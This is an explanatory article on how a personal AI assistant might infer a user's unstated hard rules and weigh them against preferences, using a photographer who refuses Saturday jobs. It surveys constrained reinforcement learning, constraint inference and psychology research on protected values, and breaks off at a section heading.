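# Acting on one person's inferred rules: lexicographic ordering, constrained optimisation, shields and large penalties compared

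## The decision problem: one person's rules and a menu of options

A personal AI assistant that books travel, buys things, and accepts or declines work for one person has to respect what that person will never accept and weigh everything else they care about. A hard constraint, or hard rule, is a requirement that no amount of benefit elsewhere can justify breaking. A weighted trade-off scores the options by a weighted sum, so enough of one good makes up for the loss of another. For example, a traveller might have a hard constraint of spending no more than €900 and a preference for spending about €700, and might pay €750 for a much better hotel. *Learning What to Ask for Tomorrow* (2026), a paper on web agents that learn their users' preferences over time, distinguishes a hard budget ceiling from an ideal range in its prompts to the model.

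People who plan for others also distinguish constraints from preferences, and they often have to guess at both. In *How Constraints and Preferences Shape Travel Planning*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight travellers and nine travel agents, and they describe planning as a matter of "constraints to satisfy and preferences to balance". One agent always asked new clients about a memorable trip. When they described a dinner in Paris, she concluded that food mattered to them. A wrong guess of this kind does little harm, since the client only gets a restaurant they didn't need. Concluding that a client will *never* do something is a much stronger claim, and an assistant that acts on it removes options before the client sees them.

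Even written rules give assistants trouble. Liu (2026), in *SovereignPA-Bench*, tested 17 open-weight models on simulated bookings under standing instructions to stay under a hard budget, take the cheapest option that met the user's requirements, and ask before sharing certain details. In 12% of the test situations no option qualified, so the right action was to book nothing. The models' success rates ranged from 2% to 82%, while two simple rule-based programs reached 100%. Most of the models were small, and success also required an honest report at the end, so their scores are a poor guide to how well the strongest assistants keep rules. The programs' results do show that keeping explicit rules is a solvable problem. The problem is harder when nobody has written the rule down and the assistant must infer it from the person's past behaviour.

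### A photographer who has refused every Saturday job

A freelance photographer has refused all 20 paid Saturday jobs offered so far and has never said why. An assistant now handles the bookings and can choose one of four options. The figures are illustrative.

| Option | Utility | Chance of work on a Saturday |
|---|---|---|
| A: a Saturday wedding | 100 | 100% |
| B: a Friday job | 60 | 5%, if it runs into Saturday |
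| C: a weekday job | 40 | 0.1%, if the client moves it to Saturday |
| D: no job | 0 | 0% |

The utilities already include any ordinary dislike of Saturday work. If the photographer would merely rather have the day off, the wedding's score of 100 is what remains after subtracting for that. An assistant that subtracted more points because the wedding falls on a Saturday would count the same dislike twice, so only a rule can count further against A.

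So an assistant that ignores the possibility of a rule takes the wedding, while one that is sure of the rule and tolerates no risk takes nothing, because even the weekday job has one chance in a thousand of ending up on a Saturday. Most people would probably think the second assistant had made a mistake, and much of the difficulty of the subject is in identifying it.

The obvious fifth option is to ask the photographer. Zhou, Chen and He (2026), in *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization*, treat clarification as an action an AI system can choose, alongside answering or refusing. In Liu's benchmark, a program that asked before every step also succeeded every time, but it put 2.12 unnecessary questions to the user per booking. The menu above omits asking on the assumption that the offers would lapse before the photographer could reply, so each method has to decide despite its uncertainty.

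### The vocabulary of the problem

The methods for combining rules with utility come largely from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards how to act. Researchers describe a problem as a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of step-by-step choice with states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards. The MDP terms below follow *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024).

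| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| State | The situation in which the assistant chooses | Monday morning, three offers in the inbox, a free weekend |
| Action | Something the assistant can do in that state | Accept the Friday job |
| Transition probability | The chance that an action leads to a particular next state | 5% that the Friday job runs into Saturday |
| Policy | A recipe that gives the probability of each action in each state | Accept a weekday job if there is one, otherwise decline |
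| Reward | A number for how good one step is | 60 for the Friday job |
| Weighted utility | The sum of an option's features, each multiplied by a weight | 75 points for the fee, less 3 hours' travel at 5 points an hour, makes 60 |
| Constraint cost | A separate number that records breaches | 1 if the photographer works on a Saturday, 0 if not |
| Posterior probability of a rule | How likely it is, given the behaviour so far, that the person really holds the rule | 0.78 after the 20 refusals |

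In a problem with several steps, a policy's value is the expected sum of its rewards, usually with later rewards discounted. The photographer's menu involves only one step, so an option's value is its utility.

The cost is kept separate from the reward because a weighted sum allows a gain to make up for any loss. Zhou and colleagues object that some losses can't be offset this way. A helpful answer, for example, does not excuse a breach of privacy. They also prove that if two actions have the same scores in two situations, but a hard constraint that applies in only one situation changes their right order, no set of weights can order them correctly in both. For the photographer, a Friday wedding and a Saturday wedding with the same fee, hours and travel would get the same total under any weights if the score had no entry for the day of the week.

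The result is correct but narrower than it may sound. The problem arises because the score leaves out the day, as the paper acknowledges, and adding an entry for the day would fix it. Whether a weighted sum with that entry can have the same effect as a rule is a separate question, which depends on the size of the weight and the other options on the menu.

### Hard and soft constraints

The formal difference between hard and soft constraints is a difference in one number. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, review the methods for inferring the constraints someone obeys from demonstrations of their behaviour, a field known by the initials ICRL. In its simplest form the problem they start from is

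maximise E[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)]  subject to  E[Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ ε

where E stands for the expected value, r is the reward and c the cost at step t, γ is the discount, and ε is the cost that the problem allows. If ε equals the minimum attainable cost, which earlier work usually takes to be zero, the constraint is hard. If ε is above the minimum, the constraint is soft: some courses of events may cost more than ε, provided that others cost less and the average stays within the limit.

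On the photographer's menu, the expected costs are 1 for the wedding, 0.05 for the Friday job, 0.001 for the weekday job and 0 for no job. With ε at zero, only D (no job) is permissible. Costs are never negative, so an option's expected cost can be zero only if it has no chance of a positive cost. The hard constraint is then equivalent to what Wachi and colleagues list as an "almost surely" constraint, which must hold with probability 1. Raising ε to 0.001 also permits the weekday job, and raising it to 0.05 permits the Friday job as well.

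Despite its name, a soft constraint differs from a weighted trade-off. With ε at 0.05, no fee makes it permissible to accept the wedding outright, whereas under a weighted trade-off a large enough fee would always justify accepting it.

The survey's definition sets the limit ε to the minimum cost over trajectories (single courses of events), not over policies. This makes no difference while D is available. But suppose the photographer has promised an agency to take some job this week, so D is no longer available. The lowest-cost trajectory, a weekday job that is not moved, still has zero cost, so the limit is zero. No option guarantees zero cost, so none is permitted. If ε were instead the lowest *expected* cost on the menu, 0.001, the weekday job would be permitted.

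Limiting expected cost also differs from limiting the chance of a breach when choices repeat. For a single choice with a cost of 0 or 1, the expected cost equals the chance of a breach. But twenty Friday jobs would bring one Saturday breach on average and a 64% chance of at least one. Wachi and colleagues treat the two limits as different problems, and a person who says "never" is presumably concerned with the chance of even one breach.

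### Four architectures

Four standard methods combine rules with utility. Lexicographic optimisation does as well as possible on the first objective, here keeping the rule, and uses the next only to choose among the options that remain. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) maximises reward while keeping expected total cost within a budget. A shield removes or replaces forbidden actions before the assistant carries them out. The large-penalty method subtracts a fixed number of utility points, the penalty weight M, whenever an action breaks a rule, and then maximises the resulting total.

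The labels overlap in practice. Zhou and colleagues recommend a "hierarchical or lexicographic" structure that first filters out every action that violates an active constraint, much as a shield does, and then maximises the softer preferences over the remaining actions. The methods differ more in the guarantees claimed for them. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a shield that confines a learning agent to policies that guarantee safety, with high confidence, and otherwise restricts it as little as possible. *Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework for Multi-Year Asset Management Under Budget Constraints* (2025), on infrastructure upkeep, describes fixed penalties as easy to implement but says they do not guarantee that the learned policy will stay within the limit.

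The methods can also lead to different behaviour when the rule is known exactly. In a small example in *ProSh* (2025), the best policy under a cost budget takes a costly action half the time, while a classic shield would always block that action.

### Three things the assistant may not know

Engineers developed these methods largely for rules they could write down themselves. The photographer's assistant has to guess the rules, and the guess can be wrong in three separate places.

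The rule may not exist. A photographer who has refused twenty Saturday jobs may never work on a Saturday, or may have had twenty poor offers. In *Discretizing Dynamics for Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference*, Stocking, McPherson and colleagues (2021) want to find both the most likely constraint and "the probability of there being a constraint at all". In the example, that probability is 0.78.

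Mistaking a preference for a rule is easy to do and hard to notice. In *PersEvalBench*, Liu, Nayyeri and colleagues (2026) sort what an assistant knows about a user into information to ignore, information that may guide a response, and information that the response must satisfy. They tested whether language models could spot responses that misuse this information. When the fault was "over-dominance", in which a mild preference acts as the main filter, four of the models recognised between 11% and 43% of the bad responses. Human annotators who did not see the intended answers agreed with them 86% of the time, so the categories are not perfectly clear to people either.

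It is also unclear what the rule covers. The photographer has refused *paid* jobs, but any rule behind those refusals might extend to an unpaid shoot for a friend or an evening of editing at home, and it might start at sunset on Friday. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of assistants with lasting memory, lists what to settle for any stored preference: which tasks, tools and time windows it governs, and whether it is advisory or has become a default that the assistant acts on.

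*The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026) formalises this. It defines sc(H) as the set of situations in which a history H warrants a learned preference, and sc(m) as the set of situations that the assistant's own note m covers. The note overgeneralises if sc(m) contains anything outside sc(H). In the paper's experiments, a user told an agent during a minor file clean-up that it need not keep asking for confirmation. The agents then wrote notes for future sessions, and 93% of 599 notes were broader than the instruction, by about two levels on a five-level scale. Some agents also acted too broadly when they had the raw transcript, so careful wording alone does not solve the problem.

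Those notes widened a permission, which made the agents reckless. Widening a prohibition in the same way makes an assistant too cautious, so the photographer loses harmless work and may never learn of it. An assistant that reads a prohibition too narrowly breaks it. In the worked example, the rule, if it exists, covers all paid work on a Saturday, including finishing a job that began on Friday.

Finally, the assistant may not know whether an action will break the rule. This uncertainty is about Friday's schedule and the weekday client, not the photographer's values. The ICRL survey by Liu and colleagues distinguishes between uncertainty caused by chance in the environment and uncertainty caused by limited data. The 5% and the 0.1% reflect chance. Doubts about whether the rule exists and what it covers come from limited data, so more observations or one frank answer would reduce them.

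With the coverage fixed, an option's violation probability is the probability that the rule is real multiplied by the probability that the option would break it. For the Friday job, this is 0.78 × 0.05 = 0.039. The product doesn't show how much of the risk comes from each uncertainty. An option certain to break a rule that has only a 3.9% chance of being real has the same violation probability, but asking the photographer whether the rule is real would settle that case. If the photographer confirmed the rule for the Friday job, there would still be a 5% chance of the job running into Saturday.

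## What makes a rule hard, and whether people have such rules

Economists describe a trade-off by its rate of substitution, which is how much of one good a person needs in return for giving up a unit of another. If the photographer would work a Saturday for an extra €2,000 but not for less, the rate is €2,000 per Saturday. If the photographer has a hard rule against working Saturdays, no sum is enough and the rate is infinite. *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?* (Baron and Leshner, 2000) defines protected values in this way. Psychologists use the term for values that people say no benefit could justify sacrificing. One of the paper's examples is the view that no economic gain could justify clear-cutting an old-growth forest.

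An infinite rate is a serious problem for a goal, but much less of one for a prohibition. Iliev, Sachdeva and colleagues (2009), in *Attending to Moral Values*, point out that someone who valued one thing infinitely should spend all their time and money on it. Yet even a devoted parent would presumably not break into a closed drugstore to get a thermometer for a child who might have a fever. The photographer's prohibition is less demanding, because he or she can keep every Saturday free by declining work and still has six days a week for everything else. Baron and Ritov (2009), in *Protected Values and Omission Bias as Deontological Judgments*, argue that absolute duties to act are relatively rare because they could create infinite obligations. The evidence is mixed. In the environmental scenarios of Tanner and Medin's *Protected Values* (2004), protected values were more often associated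 with a duty to act than with a prohibition.

### Five explanations for twenty refusals

A hard rule would explain why the photographer has refused every Saturday job. So would several other things.

| Explanation | What is true of the photographer | What would change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Hard rule | No benefit would justify working on a Saturday | Nothing |
| Strong preference | Saturdays have a price, and no offer has reached it | A higher fee |
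| Habit | Saturdays have always been free, and refusing is automatic | A reason to stop and think |
| Inability | There is no childcare on Saturdays | Childcare |
| Untested rule | Saturdays feel off limits, but every offer so far was poor | Unknown, perhaps even to the photographer |

If the photographer only has a strong preference, the assistant should take the wedding job, because its score of 100 already accounts for that preference. If the photographer has no childcare, the assistant should decline for now and check again later.

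A hard rule is difficult to tell from an untested one, even in a laboratory with real money. In *The price of your soul*, Berns, Bell and colleagues (2012) had 43 adults choose between opposite statements, such as believing or not believing in God. Participants could then name a price, from $1 to $100, for signing a document that gave the opposite answer, or they could refuse to sell. On average they put 58.6% of their answers up for sale, and most responses were either a price of $1 or a refusal. But as Berns and colleagues acknowledge, someone who refused might have had a non-negotiable value or might just have wanted more than $100. When participants repeated their choices 6 to 14 months later, 96.4% of the answers they had refused to sell were the same. This makes a passing whim unlikely, but a strong preference could be just as stable.

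Some people refuse even to consider putting a price on certain things. In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000) distinguish this refusal from finding a comparison difficult. Shoppers can compare apples with oranges without shame, but a person who puts a price on a friendship has failed as a friend by doing so. If the photographer thinks of Saturdays this way, the twenty refusals were made without weighing the fees. Tetlock and colleagues add that people express such values but may not act on them.

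### The argument that nobody has hard rules

People do profess absolute values, but there is a fairly simple argument that they don't really hold them:

1. If no benefit could justify breaking a rule, then making the harm smaller or less likely would not make it acceptable to break the rule for a benefit.
2. People who declare a value absolute do accept harm to it for a benefit, provided that the harm is small or unlikely enough.
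3. So the values that people declare absolute are not hard rules.

Baron and Leshner defend the part about probability by treating a choice as a policy. Over many decisions, a policy of accepting a 10% chance of losing a species will lead to a loss about 10% of the time. Anyone who thinks no benefit could make up for losing a species should therefore reject the policy too.

A person with a hard rule can still think that two breaches are worse than one, or that a large risk of a breach is worse than a small one. But they can't accept any breach, or any risk of one, in exchange for some *other* good. The argument therefore needs evidence that people will make this exchange, not just that they care about the number of breaches or the size of the risk.

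### Asking people to think of exceptions

Baron and Leshner first tried asking people to reconsider their answers. In Experiment 1, Leshner read 13 situations to 50 students and asked whether each was unacceptable no matter how great the benefits. The students said yes in 57% of cases, ranging from 28% for eating tuna when the fishing boats kill dolphins to 90% for a manufacturer dumping trash in a river. She then asked them to imagine benefits that would make each act acceptable. They could do this for 53% of the values they had called absolute, but only 23% of these counterexamples led them to change their answer. In total, they changed 10% of their absolute answers.

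Experiment 2 tested whether "never" was shorthand for a more careful view, such as that exceptions exist but people are so bad at recognising them that it is best never to try. Its 50 participants gave that answer in 9% of cases. In 38%, they said they could not imagine any situation in which the act would be acceptable. In another 7%, they said they could imagine exceptions but that these do not happen in the real world. In 28%, they called the act unacceptable "as a general rule", with exceptions when one is sure enough.

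Experiment 3 combined the wider choice of answers with a challenge. People again protected 57% of the values at the start. They found counterexamples to 34% of the challenged values, then stopped protecting 40% of the values for which they had found one and 5% of the others. The overall share of protected values fell only from 57% to 54%, partly because some unchallenged answers changed in the opposite direction.

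Experiment 4 gives better evidence that the challenge itself changes people's minds, because it compared challenged and unchallenged items within the same people. Some participants had to think of counterexamples for only half of the items. On those items, the share of absolute answers fell from 48% to 34%, while on the rest it stayed about the same (46% before, 47% after).

The details of Experiment 4 make the result weaker evidence against hard rules than it first appears. When challenged on 51 absolute answers, participants withdrew 17. In nine of those 17 cases, they had thought of giving up some of a good to protect more of the same good, such as sacrificing one species to save several. Only six withdrawals followed an exchange for a different sort of good. Similarly, agreeing to work one Saturday to avoid working three would not show that the photographer would work Saturdays for money.

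These experiments show that some people say "never" too quickly. They don't show that everybody does, since most of the absolute answers didn't change. But an unchanged answer is weak evidence of a hard rule, because the person may have failed to imagine a good enough offer.

### Small risks and small harms

In Experiment 6, Baron and Leshner supplied the offers themselves. They asked 49 people to imagine being a US official deciding whether to recommend approval of a genetically engineered wheat. The possible harms ranged from stomach aches in one eater per million to the extinction of several wild species. The benefits ranged from cheaper American wheat to halving child malnutrition in the world's poorest countries. For each pair of harm and benefit, participants rated 16 combinations of probabilities and then said whether any chance of harm could be low enough. Baron and Leshner counted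 a value as protected if the person would accept the wheat only if there was no chance of harm, or would not accept it even then.

The table gives the share of cases in which people approved the wheat when the benefit was certain.

| Chance of harm | Value protected | Value not protected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000,000 | 43.0% | 85.5% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 28.2% | 72.4% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9.6% | 50.6% |
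| 1 in 10 | 7.5% | 33.7% |

People with protected values clearly did respond to probability, as the argument requires. But they still withheld approval in 57% of cases when the chance of harm was one in ten million, which is about as close to a hard rule as a questionnaire is likely to show. However, some of them may have objected to genetic engineering itself, because the definition of protected values included people who would reject the engineered wheat even if it did no harm.

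The photographer's weekday job carries a one-in-a-thousand risk of Saturday work. At that risk, people with protected values approved the wheat in fewer than a tenth of cases. Deaths and extinctions are far worse than a shoot that moves to Saturday, so this doesn't mean the photographer would turn the job down. But an assistant shouldn't assume that a person with an absolute rule will accept a risk that small.

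Baron and Leshner suggest that these results may be compatible with hard rules because people may treat very low probabilities as zero. If so, their mistake is about probability, and the value could still be absolute. Experiment 7 therefore varied the amount of harm as well as its probability. Its 52 participants considered ten harms, including the extinction of an animal species and a 10-year-old working 60 hours a week in a garment factory. The number of occurrences ranged from 1 to 125. A value now counted as protected if the participant would allow the act only when there was no chance of any harm, or thought that nobody could ever be certain enough to allow it.

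Even so, people with protected values accepted a one-in-ten-million chance of a single occurrence more than half the time. Their approval fell as the number of occurrences rose, and Baron and Leshner found no significant difference in the size of this effect between protected and unprotected values.

People may ignore a risk when its *expected* harm is small enough. This can explain why 125 occurrences should matter more than one at the same probability, which rounding small probabilities down to zero can't. At one in ten million each, 125 occurrences still come to an expected total of only one in 80,000. Someone who thinks this way has a rule with a tolerance built in. Whether that rule counts as absolute is partly a matter of definition, but an assistant would need to know the tolerance.

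For protected values, the answers also depended on the order of the questions. Participants who judged the risks first accepted the harm 36% of the time, compared with 18% for those who stated their values first. Baron and Leshner suggest that the second group may have been trying to be consistent.

### When the harm is certain

More recent experiments remove probability from the choice. In *Moral choice when harming is unavoidable*, Berman and Kupor (2020) asked 396 people about cutting down tropical rainforest trees, and 76.2% said this was unacceptable no matter how great the benefits. Participants then chose between building one water-treatment plant without cutting down any trees and building five by cutting down an acre of forest. Of those who had just called cutting down the trees unacceptable, 42.0% chose the five plants.

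This is better evidence for the argument than anything in the wheat experiment, because the harm was certain, so nobody could treat its probability as zero, and the benefit was of a different kind. It shows that a large minority of people who say "no matter how great the benefits" do not mean it literally. The other 58% kept to what they had said, although benefits can be much greater than five water-treatment plants.

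Berman and Kupor also offered the same people a choice in which one plant would require felling one acre of rainforest and five plants would require felling two. This time, 67.1% of those with the protected value chose the more destructive option. They broke their rule if it was to keep the damage as low as possible. But if it was never to fell any rainforest, both options broke it equally, so it gave them no reason to prefer one plant to five. A study with real donations found a similar shift. Supporters of the two main US parties could get an extra $2 for their own side by also giving $1 more to the other. 35.1% accepted when they could otherwise give the other side nothing, compared with 67.5% when the other side would get at least $2 either way.

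The amount also matters more for some types of wrong than for others. Rottman and Young (2019) found that people judged large harms very differently from small ones, but that the "dosage" of an impure act had much less effect on their judgments. The photographer's reason for refusing could therefore matter. Someone who keeps Saturday as a holy day might object to ten minutes' work almost as much as to ten hours, while someone protecting family time probably would not.

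### The way of asking

Psychologists had often treated insensitivity to quantity as a mark of protected values. Bartels and Medin (2007), in *Are Morally-Motivated Decision Makers Insensitive to the Consequences of their Choices?*, showed that this link can depend on how the question is asked. They gave 74 students three dilemmas. In one, a dam threatens 20 species of fish, and opening it would save them but wipe out some species downstream. Half the students said whether they would open the dam if two species would die out as a result, and then gave the largest number of extinctions they would accept. The other half said yes or no to opening it at each of 2, 6, 10, 14 and 18 extinctions.

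With the open-ended question, students who held more of the relevant protected values accepted fewer extinctions (a correlation of −0.57). With the series of yes-or-no questions, they accepted *more* (0.38). Bartels and Medin think that the open-ended question directs attention to whether to act at all, while the series directs it to the balance of consequences. They compare this to an heirloom that its owner is reluctant to sell at any price, though if the owner decides to sell, respect for the heirloom may require getting the best price possible.

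The reversal may not be robust. Iliev and colleagues, a group that includes Bartels and Medin, report that Baron and Ritov failed to reproduce it in an internet experiment. They also describe further studies in which wording had a large effect. People with protected values took account of quantity in 38% of cases when asked whether one instance of a harm is *less wrong* than two, but in 84% when asked whether two instances are *worse* than one.

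These results undermine the use of insensitivity to quantity as a test for hard rules, but they don't show that people would trade fish for money. A student who accepts two extinctions to prevent 20 is still trying to protect fish, so the choice is compatible with an infinite exchange rate between species and everything else. The results also suggest caution in interviews, because the same photographer might give quite different answers to "Would you ever work on a Saturday?" and "Would you do it for €1,000, €2,000 or €5,000?"

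### Rules in actual choices

Baron and Leshner say their results are not relevant to predicting actual behaviour. A person can sincerely hold a value, act against it and feel guilty. This limits the argument against hard rules, because an assistant needs to know what the photographer will accept in practice, and answers about wheat and rainforests may not predict that.

Tanner, Linder and Sohn (2022), in *Does moral commitment predict resistance to corruption?*, observed choices that had real consequences. In their bribery game, 76 students played public officials who could accept bribes of up to 20 tokens, worth a little under €7, at the expense of another participant. Thirteen refused every bribe. Three weeks earlier, the students had rated how far they agreed that integrity is something one should never trade. How blameworthy they found bribery predicted who would take bribes, but these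 ratings did not. The thirteen may well have had a firm rule, but the stakes were again too low to test it.

Some limits on what people will do seem to cap the harm they cause rather than ban it outright. In *Decomposing the neurocomputational mechanisms of deontological moral preferences* (Zoh, Kim and colleagues, 2026), participants decided whether one person or a group would spend time in a painful cold-water test. An absolute ban on actively causing harm would have led them to keep the default, but they showed no general tendency to do so. The model that best fitted their choices included a personal threshold for how much harm was acceptable to impose on one individual.

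In ordinary shopping, people quite often behave as if one consideration could not make up for another. Researchers call such choices non-compensatory. A standard example is the lexicographic rule, under which people choose by the most important feature and use less important ones only to break ties. In *Representation and Inference of Lexicographic Preference Models and Their Variants* (2007), Kohli and Jedidi analysed people's ratings of 16 hypothetical notebook computers. Two-thirds of the people gave ratings that fitted some kind of lexicographic rule, although only one in five fitted the standard version. One buyer ranked every 300 MHz computer above every 266 MHz one, whatever the memory, brand or price. Kohli and Jedidi also cite a study of smartphones in which about two-thirds of the subjects used lexicographic rules, and another which found that consumers use such rules when they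 have emotional reasons to avoid trade-offs.

The computer buyer probably had a limit on what they would pay for another 34 MHz. Kohli and Jedidi prove that when features have a limited number of levels, a weighted sum can produce the same ranking as a lexicographic rule. For this to work, the smallest improvement in each feature must be worth more than the largest improvements in all the less important features combined. For three yes-or-no features, weights of 4, 2 and 1 are enough, because 4 is more than 2 + 1 and 2 is more than 1. We therefore cannot tell from the ranking whether the rate of exchange between features is infinite or just large compared with the differences among the available options.

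The photographer's refusals have the same limitation. Someone who would work a Saturday for €50,000 and someone who would not do it for any sum will both turn down every realistic Saturday job. They may still disagree about the weekday job, which carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing a Saturday. That risk has an expected cost of about €50 to the first person, so an ordinary fee easily covers it. The second would refuse the job at any fee, unless their rule allows for risks that small.

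## Inferring a hard rule from behaviour

Twenty refusals can make it more likely that the photographer has a hard rule, but they can't prove it. How much more likely depends on what the photographer would have done without a rule. If someone who merely dislikes Saturday work would have accepted half of the offers, twenty refusals in a row would be extremely unlikely. If that person would have refused every offer anyway, the refusals are no evidence of a rule.

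### From twenty refusals to a probability

Suppose that before looking at the refusals, the assistant gives a hard rule against paid Saturday work a probability of 0.3. The only alternative it considers is a strong dislike of Saturday work, which would lead the photographer to refuse any one offer 90% of the time. A photographer with the rule would refuse every time. Bayes' theorem, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives

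P(rule | 20 refusals) = (0.3 × 1) / (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.9²⁰) = 0.3 / 0.385 = 0.78

Dislike alone would produce twenty refusals about 12% of the time, so they are about eight times as likely under the rule. But if the offers were so poor that the photographer would refuse 99% of them from dislike alone, dislike would produce twenty refusals 82% of the time. The posterior probability of the rule would then be 0.34, barely above the prior.

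| Prior probability of a rule | Dislike alone refuses 90% | Dislike alone refuses 95% | Dislike alone refuses 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| 0.3 | 0.78 | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| 0.5 | 0.89 | 0.74 | 0.55 |

A refusal is stronger evidence of a rule when the offer was tempting. Three refusals of offers that the photographer would otherwise have accepted half the time would raise the probability of a rule from 0.3 to 0.77, almost as much as the twenty refusals did. The wedding on the menu is tempting because it is worth 100 points even after subtracting for the dislike. If the photographer would refuse it only 5% of the time without a rule, a refusal would raise the probability from 0.78 to 0.99. But the assistant has to decide about the wedding without seeing what the photographer would do.

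The calculation also leaves out some other explanations for the refusals. For example, a photographer with no childcare on Saturdays would refuse every offer too. If the assistant gave this explanation a prior probability of 0.1 and lowered the prior for dislike to 0.6, the posterior probability of the rule would fall from 0.78 to 0.63, and the childcare problem would have a probability of 0.21. Further refusals would leave the rule three times as likely as the childcare problem, because the photographer would refuse every offer in either case. The worked example ignores this possibility and uses 0.78.

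### The prohibition that best explains the behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning usually explains behaviour by inferring the rewards that a person seems to be pursuing. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019) takes the reward as given and infers prohibitions instead. The method starts with an MDP that contains everything the person could do and how rewarding it would be, but none of the person's rules. It then finds the prohibitions that would make the observed behaviour most likely.

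Their model of the person uses the maximum-entropy principle, under which people choose more rewarding courses of action more often but sometimes choose worse ones. If a trajectory ξ has total reward R(ξ), and C is a set of prohibitions, the probability of the trajectory is

P(ξ | C) = e^R(ξ) × 1_C(ξ) / Z(C)

The feasibility indicator 1_C(ξ) equals 1 if the trajectory ξ breaks none of the prohibitions in C and 0 otherwise. Z(C) is the sum of e^R over all permitted trajectories, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. The likelihood of several independent demonstrations is the product of their probabilities.

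Adding a prohibition removes alternatives from Z(C) and leaves e^R unchanged for anything the person did, so everything still allowed becomes more likely. The best prohibition is therefore the one that removes the most probable alternatives without removing any of the demonstrations. The probable alternatives are the rewarding ones, so this generalises the point about tempting offers.

In the photographer's case, if refusing has a reward of 0, its e^R is 1, and a 90% chance of refusing means that e^R for accepting is 1/9. Z is then 10/9 without the rule. Adding the rule reduces Z to 1 and raises the probability of a refusal from 0.9 to 1. Over twenty refusals, this raises the likelihood by a factor of (10/9)²⁰, or 8.2, which matches the factor of about eight in the Bayesian calculation.

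If any set of prohibitions is a candidate, maximum likelihood selects the set that forbids everything the person has not yet done. Scobee and Sastry avoid this problem by considering only prohibitions on single states, actions or features. They add these one at a time, best first, and stop when another would hardly improve the match between predicted and observed behaviour. They measure the mismatch by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, and in their main experiments they require each addition to reduce it by more than 0.1.

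By that standard, the Saturday rule would barely pass if dislike alone would lead the person to refuse 90% of offers (an improvement of 0.105) and would clearly fail if it would lead them to refuse 99% (0.010). But the measure depends on the proportions in the data, not the amount, so a single refusal would give the same result as twenty, although the Bayesian posterior after one refusal is only 0.32. This matters little to an engineer who can collect a hundred demonstrations, but it makes the test unsuitable for an assistant that has seen a person make only a few choices.

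In a simulated 9-by-9 grid with 100 demonstrations, the method found most of the true constraints. It missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, because the goal was to the right and hardly anyone would have moved that way even without the ban. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a low threshold, the learned constraints could match the behaviour closely even though many of them were false. Scobee and Sastry also tracked 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor. The method correctly inferred an obstacle in the middle, but it also marked as forbidden three squares that were not part of the obstacle.

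The feasibility indicator also means that if the photographer had accepted even one Saturday job, the data would have zero likelihood under a rule against Saturday work, whatever the reason for the exception. Scobee and Sastry acknowledge that their method can learn a constraint only if every demonstration respects it.

### Planning, comparing and adding constraints

Inverse constrained reinforcement learning extends this idea to problems where listing every possible trajectory is impractical. The survey by Liu and colleagues describes the usual procedure as a loop:

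1. Find the best policy under the current constraints, starting with none.
2. Compare its behaviour with the person's.
3. Add constraints where the policy does something that the person avoids, and return to step 1.

The loop ends when the policy reproduces the person's behaviour. In the photographer's case, the first plan accepts well-paid Saturday jobs. The photographer never did, so the second plan leaves Saturdays free and takes Friday jobs. If the photographer often worked on Fridays, the loop can stop there. But if the photographer passed over Friday jobs for an unrelated reason missing from the reward, the loop will forbid Friday jobs as well.

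In larger problems, a neural network estimates how feasible each action is in each state, on a scale from 0 to 1. Training raises this number for what the person did and lowers it for what the current policy does. Many constraints can explain the same behaviour, so researchers usually favour those that forbid less. In one of the survey's illustrations, three sets of forbidden regions each explain the same walk around the middle of a grid. The smallest set includes only the region that forced the detour.

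Preferring small constraints makes an assistant less likely to forbid too much, but the smallest rule that explains a person's behaviour may not be the rule they hold. "No paid weddings on Saturdays" would explain twenty refused weddings, even if the photographer would refuse all Saturday work.

The loop also has to allow for chance. The survey describes a method by McPherson and colleagues that treats an action as feasible if its probability of leading to a forbidden state is below a threshold, and also estimates that threshold from the data. For example, if the photographer regularly accepted Friday jobs with a 5% chance of running into Saturday, that would suggest that any Saturday rule allows a risk of that size, unless the photographer hadn't noticed the risk.

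### A distribution over constraints

Most of these methods return a single best set of constraints, so an assistant that acts on it treats a rule with probability 0.51 the same as one with probability 0.99. Bayesian methods keep the uncertainty. The survey describes one by Papadimitriou and colleagues that repeatedly samples a set of forbidden states and a penalty for entering them, then calculates how likely the demonstrations would be under each sample. This gives a posterior distribution over the forbidden states and the penalty, though the method is practical mainly when the number of states is finite.

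*Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2022) presents an approximate version for continuous problems. For each action in each state, this version estimates a probability distribution for the feasibility score instead of a single number. An assistant that kept only the average would lose the distinction between two cases. A mean feasibility of 0.22 could come from a distribution with most of its weight near 0 and 1, in which case the action is either forbidden or fine, and probably forbidden. It could also come from a distribution tightly packed around 0.22, in which case the action is fairly certain to be partly acceptable. The photographer's 0.78 describes the first kind of uncertainty.

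Liu, Luo and colleagues tested four methods on five simulated robots and two highway-driving tasks. They had imposed the true constraints themselves, so they could count breaches. On one robot task, policies trained with their method broke the constraint in 0% of runs, compared with 40% and 47% for two of the alternatives. On another robot task, policies trained with their method broke it in 59% of runs, and on the driving tasks in 24% and 31%. No method was consistently best. When they added demonstrations that broke the constraint, performance generally got worse, and even the most robust method got much worse once 80% of the demonstrations contained a breach.

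These breach rates are far too high for rules that a person would never accept breaking. A later variant lets the user choose the required level of confidence that the inferred constraint is at least as strict as the true one. But this confidence depends on the model of the person being correct, especially the reward.

### Why behaviour cannot separate rewards from rules

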